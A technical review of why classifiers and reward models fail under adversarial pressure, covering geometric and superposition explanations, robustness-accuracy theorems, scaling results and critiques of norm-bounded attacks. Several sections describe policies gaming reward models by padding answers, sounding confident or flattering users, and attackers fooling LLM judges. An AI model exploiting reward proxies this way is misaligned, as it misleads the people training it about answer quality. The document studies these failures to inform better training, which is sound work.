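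With random labels, they scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR10 images filtered through the more robust networks, where chance is 10%. With labels chosen by a fixed rule, they scored only 13% to 14% on the filtered CIFAR10 images, but 22% to 25% on the filtered ImageNet-9 images, where chance is 11%. Springer and colleagues conclude that many of the breakable patterns are entangled with the ones people recognize. If they are right, developers can't simply delete the breakable patterns as meaningless, because some of them carry information about real features such as whiskers.

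### Two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) gives an explanation that doesn't depend on which patterns a network learns. The task is to separate two classes of points in 500 dimensions, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. A classifier only has to work out how far each point is from the centre.

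"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network on 50 million random points from two concentric spheres to classify which sphere each point came from. The network made no errors on 10 million new random points from each sphere. A search using projected gradient descent (PGD) still found errors, even though it put each point back on its own sphere after every step, so that every point was a valid input with a known label. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

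A simpler network makes it easier to see how this can happen. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, it calculates

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and assigns the point z to the outer sphere if the total is above 1. It is perfect only if every weight α lies between about 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the 500 weights were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the weights that are too high and those that are too low cancel out. A search can move the point toward one axis with a bad weight, where nothing cancels.

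Gilmer and colleagues also started this network with weights that made no errors, then trained it further to reduce its average loss. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps their search could find errors.

They also prove a limit that applies to any classifier for this task. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

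Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error within about 0.10 on average. At an error rate of one in a million, the limit is still only about 0.21. The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. Even if all the errors sit together around one pole, a patch covering 1% of the surface reaches nearly to the equator and so comes close to almost every point.

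However, photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues found that the limit doesn't explain errors on handwritten digits. They described a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so a network could be much more robust without being more accurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, also concludes that this geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that classifies even the spheres almost perfectly under attack after training on a modest amount of data.

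The number of dimensions seems to matter for real images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that, across several kinds of network, adversarial examples become easier to make as images get larger. It leaves open whether the data or the network design is responsible.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They collected images that a network assigned to a class with over 90% confidence and estimated how many dimensions these images filled. For CIFAR10, whose images each consist of 3,072 numbers, they filled about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of one class filled only about 10 or 20. If the region a network classifies as "cat" extends in nearly every direction, then any picture is close to it. Across 18 networks, those whose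 regions had fewer dimensions were more accurate under attack.

That correlation doesn't show which causes which. The estimate may also partly be another measure of the same problem, because Salvatore and colleagues started each image from random noise, which already varies in every direction, and stopped changing it as soon as the network was confident.

### Many features in few dimensions

Several recent explanations concern the way a network stores what it has learned. Researchers call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer that outputs 20 numbers can store 20 features as directions at right angles to one another. If it stores 100, the directions overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others. The network's reading of feature j is

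aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ),

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ·vⱼ is the overlap between the two directions. Ordinary inputs activate only a few features at a time, so the added sum stays small.

An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, and the attacker can change any feature by up to 0.2. Changing the target directly adds up to 0.2 to its reading, but changing the 50 others adds up to 50 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1.0. This would explain why the changes look like noise to a person, since they affect dozens of features unrelated to the target.

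Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks packed in more of them and became easier to attack, apart from a dip where they stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training made the networks pack in fewer features. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but their evidence from a full-sized image network is indirect because they could not change how tightly it packed its features. They found only that a tool for separating a network's features worked better on more robust versions, as one would expect if those versions packed in fewer.

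Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled how tightly a network packed its features by narrowing a layer. They used an artificial task where they could recalculate the right answer after every change to the input. When the layer had one dimension for each class, all 1,000 attacks failed. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and they closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between features. Attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when the data determined how the networks arranged their features, and 5% of the time when it did not.

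In image classifiers with ten classes, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes very well when the last layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16). The strongest result therefore comes from an unusually constrained network, which classified only 59% of ordinary images correctly. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that packing is enough to cause the weakness but isn't the only cause.

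Gorton and Lewis also disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about where fragility comes from. They argue that the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which features it overlaps with. They reinterpret the experiment with wrong-looking labels by arguing that the small changes activate combinations of useful features, so a new network can learn something real from them.

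Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine the two accounts. He gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the weak ones standing in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at every setting he tried, which left fewer features to pack. But the set-up made this outcome likely, because no weak feature could be larger than 0.2, while the attacker could typically change an input by a total of 1 or more, enough to wipe out any weak feature. Real non-robust features may be harder to tell apart from robust ones.

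### What each explanation would have developers do

| Cause of the errors | Likely cure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Useful patterns that break easily | Remove them from the data, or train against attacks on them | The model loses information that helps on ordinary inputs |
| Overfitting to wrong labels | Cleaner labels, more data or shorter training | The useful but breakable patterns remain |
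| A small error rate in many dimensions | A far lower error rate | Even a huge reduction moves the nearest error only slightly further away |
| Too many features in too few dimensions | Wider layers or fewer features | A network may leave most of the extra dimensions unused |

The last difficulty appeared in experiments by Stevinson and colleagues. The final layer of their image network had 384 dimensions, but under a common technique for preventing overfitting, the network used between 6 and 29 of them. The effects of packing grew as it used fewer dimensions.

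The causes also differ in whether a second opinion helps. Suppose a developer trains two reward models separately and distrusts any answer that only one of them scores highly. That should catch most errors of Nakkiran's kind, which fooled a new network less than 2% of the time. It would be much less useful against shared patterns, since ordinary attacks fooled a new network 52% or 82% of the time. (Whether robustness must cost accuracy is a separate question, with its own theorems.)

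### Answer length in reward models

Reward models can also learn patterns that hold in ordinary answers but can be broken, including some that anyone can see. Suppose each useful point in an ordinary answer takes about 50 words. The number of words then predicts the number of useful points, and a reward model that uses length will do better on test data. But a policy can double an answer's length without making it more useful, by making every point twice.

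Confident tone and neat formatting could work in the same way. People who know a subject often write about it confidently, and people who take care over an answer often lay it out well. If these cues predict approval, a reward model that ignored them would be less accurate on ordinary answers, so a developer who looks only at average error has no reason to remove them. But a policy optimized against the reward model can learn to sound confident without knowing more.

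Length is the easiest of these cues to measure. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between a standard reward model's scores and answer length, even though the training data contained no explicit preference for length. Length could therefore account for about 28% of the variation in scores. The most effective correction in the comparison lowered the correlation only to 0.468, or about 22% of the variation.

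Longer answers may really be better, so a correlation like this isn't necessarily a mistake. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies from 2020 to 2026 in which reward models favoured longer answers regardless of content quality.

The effect of optimization is clearer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to score well on a reward model. With a standard method, the model's average answer on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). A method that took length into account kept the average at 1,178 tokens and raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, a gain at least comparable to the standard method's. The model could evidently improve without writing more, so most of the extra length under the standard method was probably padding.

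Removing the cue from the reward model is harder. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study that tried two methods, balancing the lengths of the training answers and separating length from the rest of the score. Both weakened the link between score and length, but they also made the reward model worse at predicting people's preferences. On questions where people preferred the longer answer, its failure rate more than doubled. One would expect this if length carries real information. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* found no loss in the reasoning or knowledge of policies trained with its corrected reward model, but the correction left most of the correlation in place.

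Scoring can favor longer answers even when developers replace the learned reward model with a written checklist. In one case that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, 90.2% of the checklist's weight was on items that gave credit for including something, and longer answers to the same question tended to satisfy more of them.

Correcting for length may also just replace one bias with another. Reward models rely on several cues that each carry some information about quality, and *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when developers suppress one, optimization can shift to another. A policy that can no longer raise its score by writing more might raise it by flattering the user, since the people who compare answers systematically reward flattery too. The reward model would then be predicting their approval correctly, so testing it against more of their judgements would not reveal the problem.

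## Does robustness cost more data or some accuracy?

Adversarial training made the networks of Mądry and colleagues less accurate on ordinary photographs, and they still misclassified more than half of the photographs altered to fool them. The networks may have needed more training examples, or perhaps no classifier could do well on both kinds of image, however much data it had. In 2018, theorists built a simple task to illustrate each possibility.

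Both tasks concern robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker alters them. The attacker is norm-bounded, which means it can move each input at most a small fixed distance. Here, it can change each number in the input by up to ε.

### A task that needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied inputs made of d numbers. A label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

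x = y·θ + σ·noise.

Here θ is a hidden list of d numbers, each of typical size 1, and the noise added to each number is a fresh draw from a bell curve. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to the fourth root of d. When d is large, the noise in any one number is much larger than the signal, but the d numbers together still identify the class.

One labelled example is enough for ordinary classification. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get w, a rough copy of θ. To classify a new input, it multiplies each number in the input by the matching weight in w, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total. Suppose d is 10,000, σ is 5 and every entry of θ is 1 or −1. The signal contributes about 10,000 to the total. The noise mostly cancels out and has a typical size of about 2,500, so the learner is right more than 99.9% of the time.

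An attacker can push every number in whichever direction hurts, so the noise doesn't cancel out. This lets the attacker shift the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Since w comes from a single example, it is mostly noise, and its weights have an average absolute value of about 4. With ε = 0.25, the attacker can subtract about 10,000 from the total, which wipes out the signal. If the learner knew θ exactly, every weight would have an absolute value of 1, the attacker could subtract only 2,500, and the learner would almost never be wrong.

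Averaging over more examples reduces the noise in w. The table shows roughly how many examples this simple method needs when σ is half the fourth root of d and ε is 0.25.

| Numbers in each input (d) | Examples for 99% ordinary accuracy | Examples for 99% robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 15 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 | 120 |

For large d, the last column grows in proportion to √d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other method can do much better, however much computing power it uses. Any learner with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples has a robust accuracy of at most about one half, the same as guessing.

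The proof uses an attack that works on every learner. After seeing the examples, the learner has a best estimate z of the hidden list. As far as it can tell, inputs of the first class are spread around z and inputs of the second class are spread equally widely around −z. The attacker subtracts z from inputs of the first class and adds z to inputs of the second. Both classes are then spread around zero, and nothing in the examples can help the learner tell them apart. The attacker can do this only if no entry of z is larger than ε, but with few examples the entries are all small because the learner has little evidence about each entry of the hidden list.

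The attacker doesn't need to see the trained classifier, so the same shift fools every classifier trained on those examples. This may be another reason different networks share adversarial examples.

In this task robustness costs only data. A learner with enough examples gets high ordinary accuracy and high robust accuracy from the same rule.

### A better choice of classifier

The second task in the same paper shows that the need for extra data can disappear. Every number in the input is either 1 or −1, and each matches a hidden pattern for the class slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary classification, but a linear classifier, which adds up weighted numbers as before, again needs on the order of √d examples to resist even small attacks.

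But suppose the classifier first rounds every number to 1 or −1. An attacker who can change each number by less than 1 can't change its sign, so rounding undoes the attack. One example is then enough for robust classification too.

Rounding works much like the brightness cutoff that Mądry and colleagues found in their robust digit network. Schmidt and colleagues built such a cutoff into a network's first layer, and the network then needed far fewer training digits to become robust. Even with ordinary training, it was nearly as robust to attacks of size 0.1 as the best networks then known. The cutoff made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR10.

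The CIFAR10 results look more like the first task. A network trained against attacks classified the attacked training photographs almost perfectly, but got only 47% of the attacked test photographs right. Capacity can't have been the main problem, since the network was large enough to fit the training set under attack. For photographs of house numbers, with more than 600,000 training images available, ordinary accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did.

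### Examples without labels

Labels are often the expensive part of a dataset. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, prove that the extra examples in the first task don't need any. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label a much larger collection of unlabelled ones.
3. Train a new classifier on everything, this time for robustness.

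The first classifier can mislabel up to a third of the examples, because its labels are still right more often than not and the noise averages out over enough examples. This approach needs about as many examples in total as a fully labelled method would, but only as many labels as ordinary classification.

Unlabelled data also helped on real images. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled pictures to CIFAR10 and reached a robust accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for an earlier method without them. Accuracy on unaltered photographs also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. On house numbers, 531,000 extra images without their labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point. The extra images have to be relevant, though. In the theory, if only a tenth of them belong to the task, the learner needs ten times as many relevant ones.

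A more general result concerns the VC dimension of a set of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. If it is finite, a learner can find a classifier close to the best in the set from a limited number of examples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that the same holds for robust classification, but that for some sets the learner has to return a predictor from outside the set, such as a vote among many of its members. Choosing the member with the fewest errors on attacked training examples can fail, however many examples there are. Their upper bound on the number of examples needed can also grow exponentially with the VC dimension. The learner is only guaranteed to come close to the best robust accuracy available in the set, which may be poor.

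### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which more data can't help. The label y is again 1 or −1. Each input has one reliable feature and d weak ones. The reliable feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from a bell curve with mean η·y and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny.

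A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all of them predicts it well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average points toward the right label 99.9% of the time. If p is 0.95, the reliable feature is right only 95% of the time, so an ordinary classifier can gain accuracy by using the weak features.

An attacker who can change each number by 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of every weak feature from η·y to −η·y. The weak features then look exactly like those of the opposite class. The reliable feature hardly changes, because 0.06 is small compared with 1.

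To see what this does to an arbitrary classifier, call the direction in which the weak features were drawn their side. Let u be the probability that the classifier answers against that side when the reliable feature agrees with it, and v the probability that it does so when the reliable feature disagrees. On ordinary inputs the weak features are on the side of the true label, so answering against them is a mistake:

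ordinary error = p·u + (1 − p)·v ≤ δ.

After the attack, they are on the wrong side, and the classifier is right only when it answers against them. The reliable feature now disagrees with them with probability p, so

robust accuracy ≤ p·v + (1 − p)·u.

Multiplying the ordinary error by p/(1 − p) gives p·v plus a term that is at least (1 − p)·u, as long as p is at least one half. Therefore

robust accuracy ≤ δ·p/(1 − p).

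With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, this is 19%. The reliable feature is wrong in 5% of ordinary cases, and in those cases it conflicts with the weak features. A classifier that is wrong in only 1% of cases must follow the weak features in at least four out of five of those conflicts. Under attack, the features conflict in nearly every case, and the classifier still follows the weak ones.

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
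|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

A classifier that uses only the reliable feature achieves the values in the first row. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a standard linear method, adversarial training finds this classifier, while ordinary training produces one with more than 99% ordinary accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. The weak features are non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues define them, and the theorem quantifies the ordinary accuracy lost by giving them up.

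In their experiments, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on digits. The benefit shrank with more images and eventually became a loss. This is what we would expect if fragile patterns help ordinary accuracy but are hard to learn from a small dataset.

### Do photographs have this conflict?

The theorem applies to a task that Tsipras and colleagues designed so that accuracy and robustness conflict. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that common image collections don't have this conflict. For each collection, they found the two closest training images of different classes, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

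| Images | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

(The house-number and ImageNet figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.)

If the classes are at least 2r apart, a perfect robust classifier exists for any attack smaller than r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. A cat image moved by less than r is still less than r from the nearest possible cat image and more than r from every other class. For CIFAR10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the size of the usual attack. This argument doesn't apply to the task Tsipras and colleagues designed, because its bell curves overlap, leaving no gap between the classes.

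This is a good reply to the claim that robustness and accuracy must conflict for photographs. It is less useful for building a classifier, since nobody has a list of every possible cat. The measurements show that different classes are far apart, but they don't show that a new cat is closer to the known cats than to the known dogs.

Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining difficulty to training methods. Their adversarially trained CIFAR10 network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 44% of attacked test images. On images of house numbers, they combined a variant of adversarial training with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Robust accuracy rose from 54.4% to 62.4%, and ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%. So at least part of the apparent conflict between robustness and accuracy came from overfitting. They also caution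 that results on tidy benchmarks could make people overconfident, because real tasks are messier and small pixel changes are only a few of the possible attacks.

### How far scale has gone

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how much more data and larger networks would help on CIFAR10. They trained hundreds of networks on artificial images from generators of varying quality and fitted formulas to the results. For images of perfect quality, their main formula is

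loss under attack = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants to be fitted. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero and E remains. They estimate that this remainder corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The fitted formulas also showed that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their datasets. With a better balance between network size and data, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.7% robust accuracy, a record at the time. They used about 300 million different artificial images, while CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images. They estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. This estimate is a very long extrapolation, to hundreds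 of millions of times the computation their best network used. It also assumes current training methods, and a better one could change it completely.

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked why the limit should be 90% instead of 100%. Three team members classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network, and got about 64% right. If people would get all the other attacked images right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted limit. Using these answers and GPT-4's, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer fitted their labels. Some showed nothing recognizable. In others, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of a different class, and most of the people made the same "mistake" as the network. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5% and the estimate for people is 96.5%.

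Three raters from one team are too few to establish a human limit, and the close match with the formula may be partly luck. The invalid images still matter for Yang and colleagues' argument. The kind of classifier they prove exists would keep the original label on all 727, because no real image of another class is close enough. It would score 100% on the benchmark but disagree with people about what many of the images show.

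Robust accuracy has since risen only a little. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same four attacks. The table lists the most robust model for each kind of image as of July 2026. Attack sizes are on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Images | Attack size per pixel | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
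|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (10 classes) | 8 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR100 (100 classes) | 8 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these were still the best listed figures in 2025 and 2026. Robust accuracy on CIFAR10 has risen by about 30 points since Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% in 2017, and the gain is larger after accounting for the stronger attacks used now.

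The last two columns make the accuracy loss from robustness look larger than it is, because the best ordinary models often have better designs and more training data. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same design, the average loss was between 4 and 14 percentage points, depending on the images and the attack. One robust ImageNet model was 0.4 points more accurate than the ordinary version, although that version used an older training recipe. Robust models therefore often lose accuracy, but not always, which fits the view that much of the loss comes from current methods.

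*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that a tenfold increase in model size lowers the success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points on average. But most of those attacks are masks, noise and unusual styles of picture, which are easier to resist than changes found by searching for the model's errors. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, the computing power needed to defend spam-filtering language models grew as model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much.

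### Labels that come from people

Both theorems assume that a small change to a classifier's input leaves its true label unchanged. This assumption often fails for the text that a reward model scores, since adding "not" to a medical answer can turn good advice into dangerous advice. Good and bad answers can differ by one word, so developers can't rely on the separation that Yang and colleagues found between classes of photographs. They also can't use Schmidt and colleagues' formula to calculate how many comparisons they need from the dimensions of a language model.

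A reward model can illustrate the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe. Suppose people prefer the sounder of two answers 70% of the time, and a reward model predicts their preferences with 90% accuracy by also using many weak cues such as length, tone and layout. If those cues behaved like the weak features in the theorem, and a policy could reverse all of them, the model would predict preferences correctly at most 23% of the time, while a model that used only soundness would stay at 70%. A developer who compared the two on held-out data would choose the less robust one.

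That calculation assumes that people's preferences stay the same when the cues change. If people reward a confident tone, as they reward flattery, a reward model could have perfect robust accuracy and still give high scores to confident nonsense. The theorems concern how well a model matches its labels, not how well people's approval matches the true objective.

Unlabelled data may also help reward models less than it helps image classifiers. Developers can generate as many unlabelled answers as they like and let an existing reward model score them. In the task that Carmon and colleagues analysed, the wrong labels did little harm because the learner could average over them. If the existing reward model systematically overrates long answers, averaging over more of its scores won't remove that error, and the new reward model will learn it.

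More human labels would help most on inputs where people agree and the models are wrong. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found many such inputs for image classifiers. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to find pictures that two of the four confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a share of the 1,008 pictures.

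On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier matched people's choices about half the time. The average for each pair had to be 50%, because the two classifiers always disagreed and people had to choose one of their labels. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which weren't used to find the pictures, provide a fairer test. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. So people could have labeled most of these strange pictures fairly consistently, and training for robustness to small changes hadn't taught the classifiers those labels.

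## Is a small-perturbation attack a fair model of optimization?

Robust accuracy measures how accurate a model remains when an attacker can change each input only slightly. A policy being trained against a reward model can instead produce any answer. Results about small changes are therefore evidence about optimization only if resistance to small changes carries over to large ones, or if an optimizer mostly finds the same errors as an attacker.

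### The attacker and the optimizer

A model gives an input x the label f(x), and the correct label is O(x). *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls O an oracle. For pictures, O represents people's judgement, including the judgement that a picture shows nothing recognizable.

A norm-bounded adversary starts with a random example (x, y) from the data distribution D and looks for a change δ with

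f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

An unrestricted adversary looks for any recognizable input x\* with

f(x\*) ≠ O(x\*).

An optimizer looks for the input x\* with the highest proxy score P(x\*). The harm from choosing x\* is the regret, V(g) − V(x\*), where g is the available input with the highest true value V.

| | Norm-bounded adversary | Unrestricted adversary | Score-maximizing optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
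| Starting point | A random example from the data | None | None needed, though a policy starts from its usual answers |
| Budget | A distance of ε | No distance limit | No distance limit unless developers add one |
| Success | The model's label differs from the example's label | The model's label differs from the correct one | A high score, whether or not the model is wrong |
| Source of the true label | The dataset | People, who judge each new input | Nobody during the search |

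An adversary can exploit any error, but optimization favors only inputs that the model overrates. Suppose a reward model gives a good answer a terrible score because of one typo. A norm-bounded adversary that finds this typo has succeeded, while a policy in training learns to give the answer without it. Underrating does serious harm only when it affects nearly all of the best answers.

A reward model can also do very well on any test based on small edits and still be vulnerable to optimization. Suppose that editing a few words never changes the model's score by more than 0.01. A hundred such edits in a row could still raise the score by 1, the full range of values. A norm-bounded adversary has to stop after the first edit, but an optimizer can continue for as long as the score rises. (A KL penalty limits how far a policy's distribution moves as a whole, not how far any single answer is from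 the data.) Robust accuracy can therefore overstate or understate the danger from optimization.

Engineers run into overrated inputs even without an attacker. In offline optimization, they train a model on past designs, such as molecules or robot bodies, and then search for the design with the highest predicted score. Fu and Levine (2021), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, warn that a naive optimizer can easily exploit the model and return "adversarial inputs". *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) attributes the problem to overestimates on unfamiliar designs and proposes training the model not to overestimate them. This is a much weaker requirement than being right about every design. However, a search that stays very close to familiar designs may miss the best ones, which typically lie in the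 tail of the data according to *Design-Bench* (2022), a set of test problems for offline optimization.

### Why the norm ball became standard

A norm ball is the set of inputs within distance ε of an example. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains that norm balls are appealing because the example's label carries over to the inputs around it. If a photograph shows a cat, so does every image very close to it, and a program can count a model's errors on those images without a person labelling them. Goodfellow and colleagues had meant robustness within a norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped solutions would generalize. In practice, the best defences were trained directly on the toy problem and didn't seem to help much against other attacks.

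Pixel-based distance is also a poor guide to how different two images look to people. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but usually produces a large distance. By contrast, Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels.

They tested such digits on a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. Within that limit, an automatic method changed the label people gave to 37% of the digits, and careful changes by hand did so for 88%. The network's answer matched people's labels for only 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee caused these errors because it kept the network's answer the same when the digit had changed.

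A better measure of distance may not be an easy solution. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a measure that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone with such a measure could take one labelled example of each class and give every new input the label of the nearest example.

Changing one word in an answer or plan can turn it from good to bad, while two equally good explanations may share almost no phrases. A limit on the number of edits would therefore allow the harmful one-word change but rule out replacing one good explanation with the other.

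Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that researchers who attack chatbots have mostly dropped the distance limit. Instructions for a weapon are harmful whatever question produced them, so attackers have no reason to stay near any particular question. But without a starting example, researchers have no label to copy, so they commonly ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. That judge is also a learned proxy, and attackers can fool it too. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score and still miss every harmful answer that the judge misses.

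Rando and colleagues call resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness. That is right for a system with human attackers, but such resistance isn't strictly necessary for a reward model under optimization, because small changes that only lower scores do little harm.

### Attackers who ignore the rules

Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers who would limit themselves to unnoticeable changes in an input they hadn't chosen, and found no convincing case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face recognition system anything. Even the most popular example, a stop sign subtly altered to confuse a self-driving car, is unconvincing because the attacker could knock the sign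 over instead.

They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker presents unmodified, ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. It works on any model with a test error above zero, and it works better on a model that has lost ordinary accuracy in exchange for robustness. Best-of-n is similar, since it also searches only among ordinary answers.

Gilmer and colleagues tested how far a good defence would carry over by attacking the robust digit network of Mądry and colleagues with no limit on how far an altered image could be from the original. They required only that the digit stay readable. Changing only the background reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, usually within about six attempts, and required no knowledge of the network.

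Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this. He thought developers should weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness according to the conditions in which they expect to use the model. In one comparison, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers would be present at least 7.1% of the time. A reward model used to train a policy faces the equivalent of an attacker 100% of the time, because every answer it scores comes from the policy being optimized against it.

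### Maxwell's Goodhart game

Gilmer and colleagues treat adversarial examples as an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. In *The Goodhart Game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, John_Maxwell (2019) accepts their criticism of the field but doubts the analogy. He argues that under Goodhart's law, the AI system picks an input to maximize something, not because the model does badly on it, and the model may or may not do badly there. He thinks the two problems have little in common except that models make errors, although both may push inputs away from familiar data.

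Maxwell supports this with a calculation. Suppose one model is right on 99% of inputs and another on 99.9%, and their errors are independent. If someone searches for an input on which the two disagree, the better model will be right about 10 times out of 11, and each time it is right, the input counts as an adversarial example for the worse model. A model would therefore need perfect accuracy to resist every such attack, which Maxwell compares to solving general intelligence.

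The calculation works for disagreements that turn up at random in ordinary data, but may not work for those found by a powerful search. The four robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues compared were right on between 71.0% and 79.7% of ordinary test images, so the more accurate ones should have won somewhat more than half of their disagreements. But on images optimized to make two of them disagree, each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, and the more accurate ones had almost no advantage. The comparison is rough, since the ordinary test covered 1,000 classes and the optimized images only eight, but a search can evidently reach errors that ordinary accuracy doesn't predict.

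Maxwell proposed a game that he thought would measure progress on Goodhart's law more directly:

1. A program receives labelled examples of a hidden function, which stands in for what people want.
2. It chooses the input that it expects to have the highest value.
3. Its score is its regret on that function.

The organizers could reward caution by making most inputs harmful and letting the program abstain for a score of 0. They could also add errors to the labels, or restrict the choice to a region with few or no labelled examples so that the program couldn't simply copy the best input it had seen.

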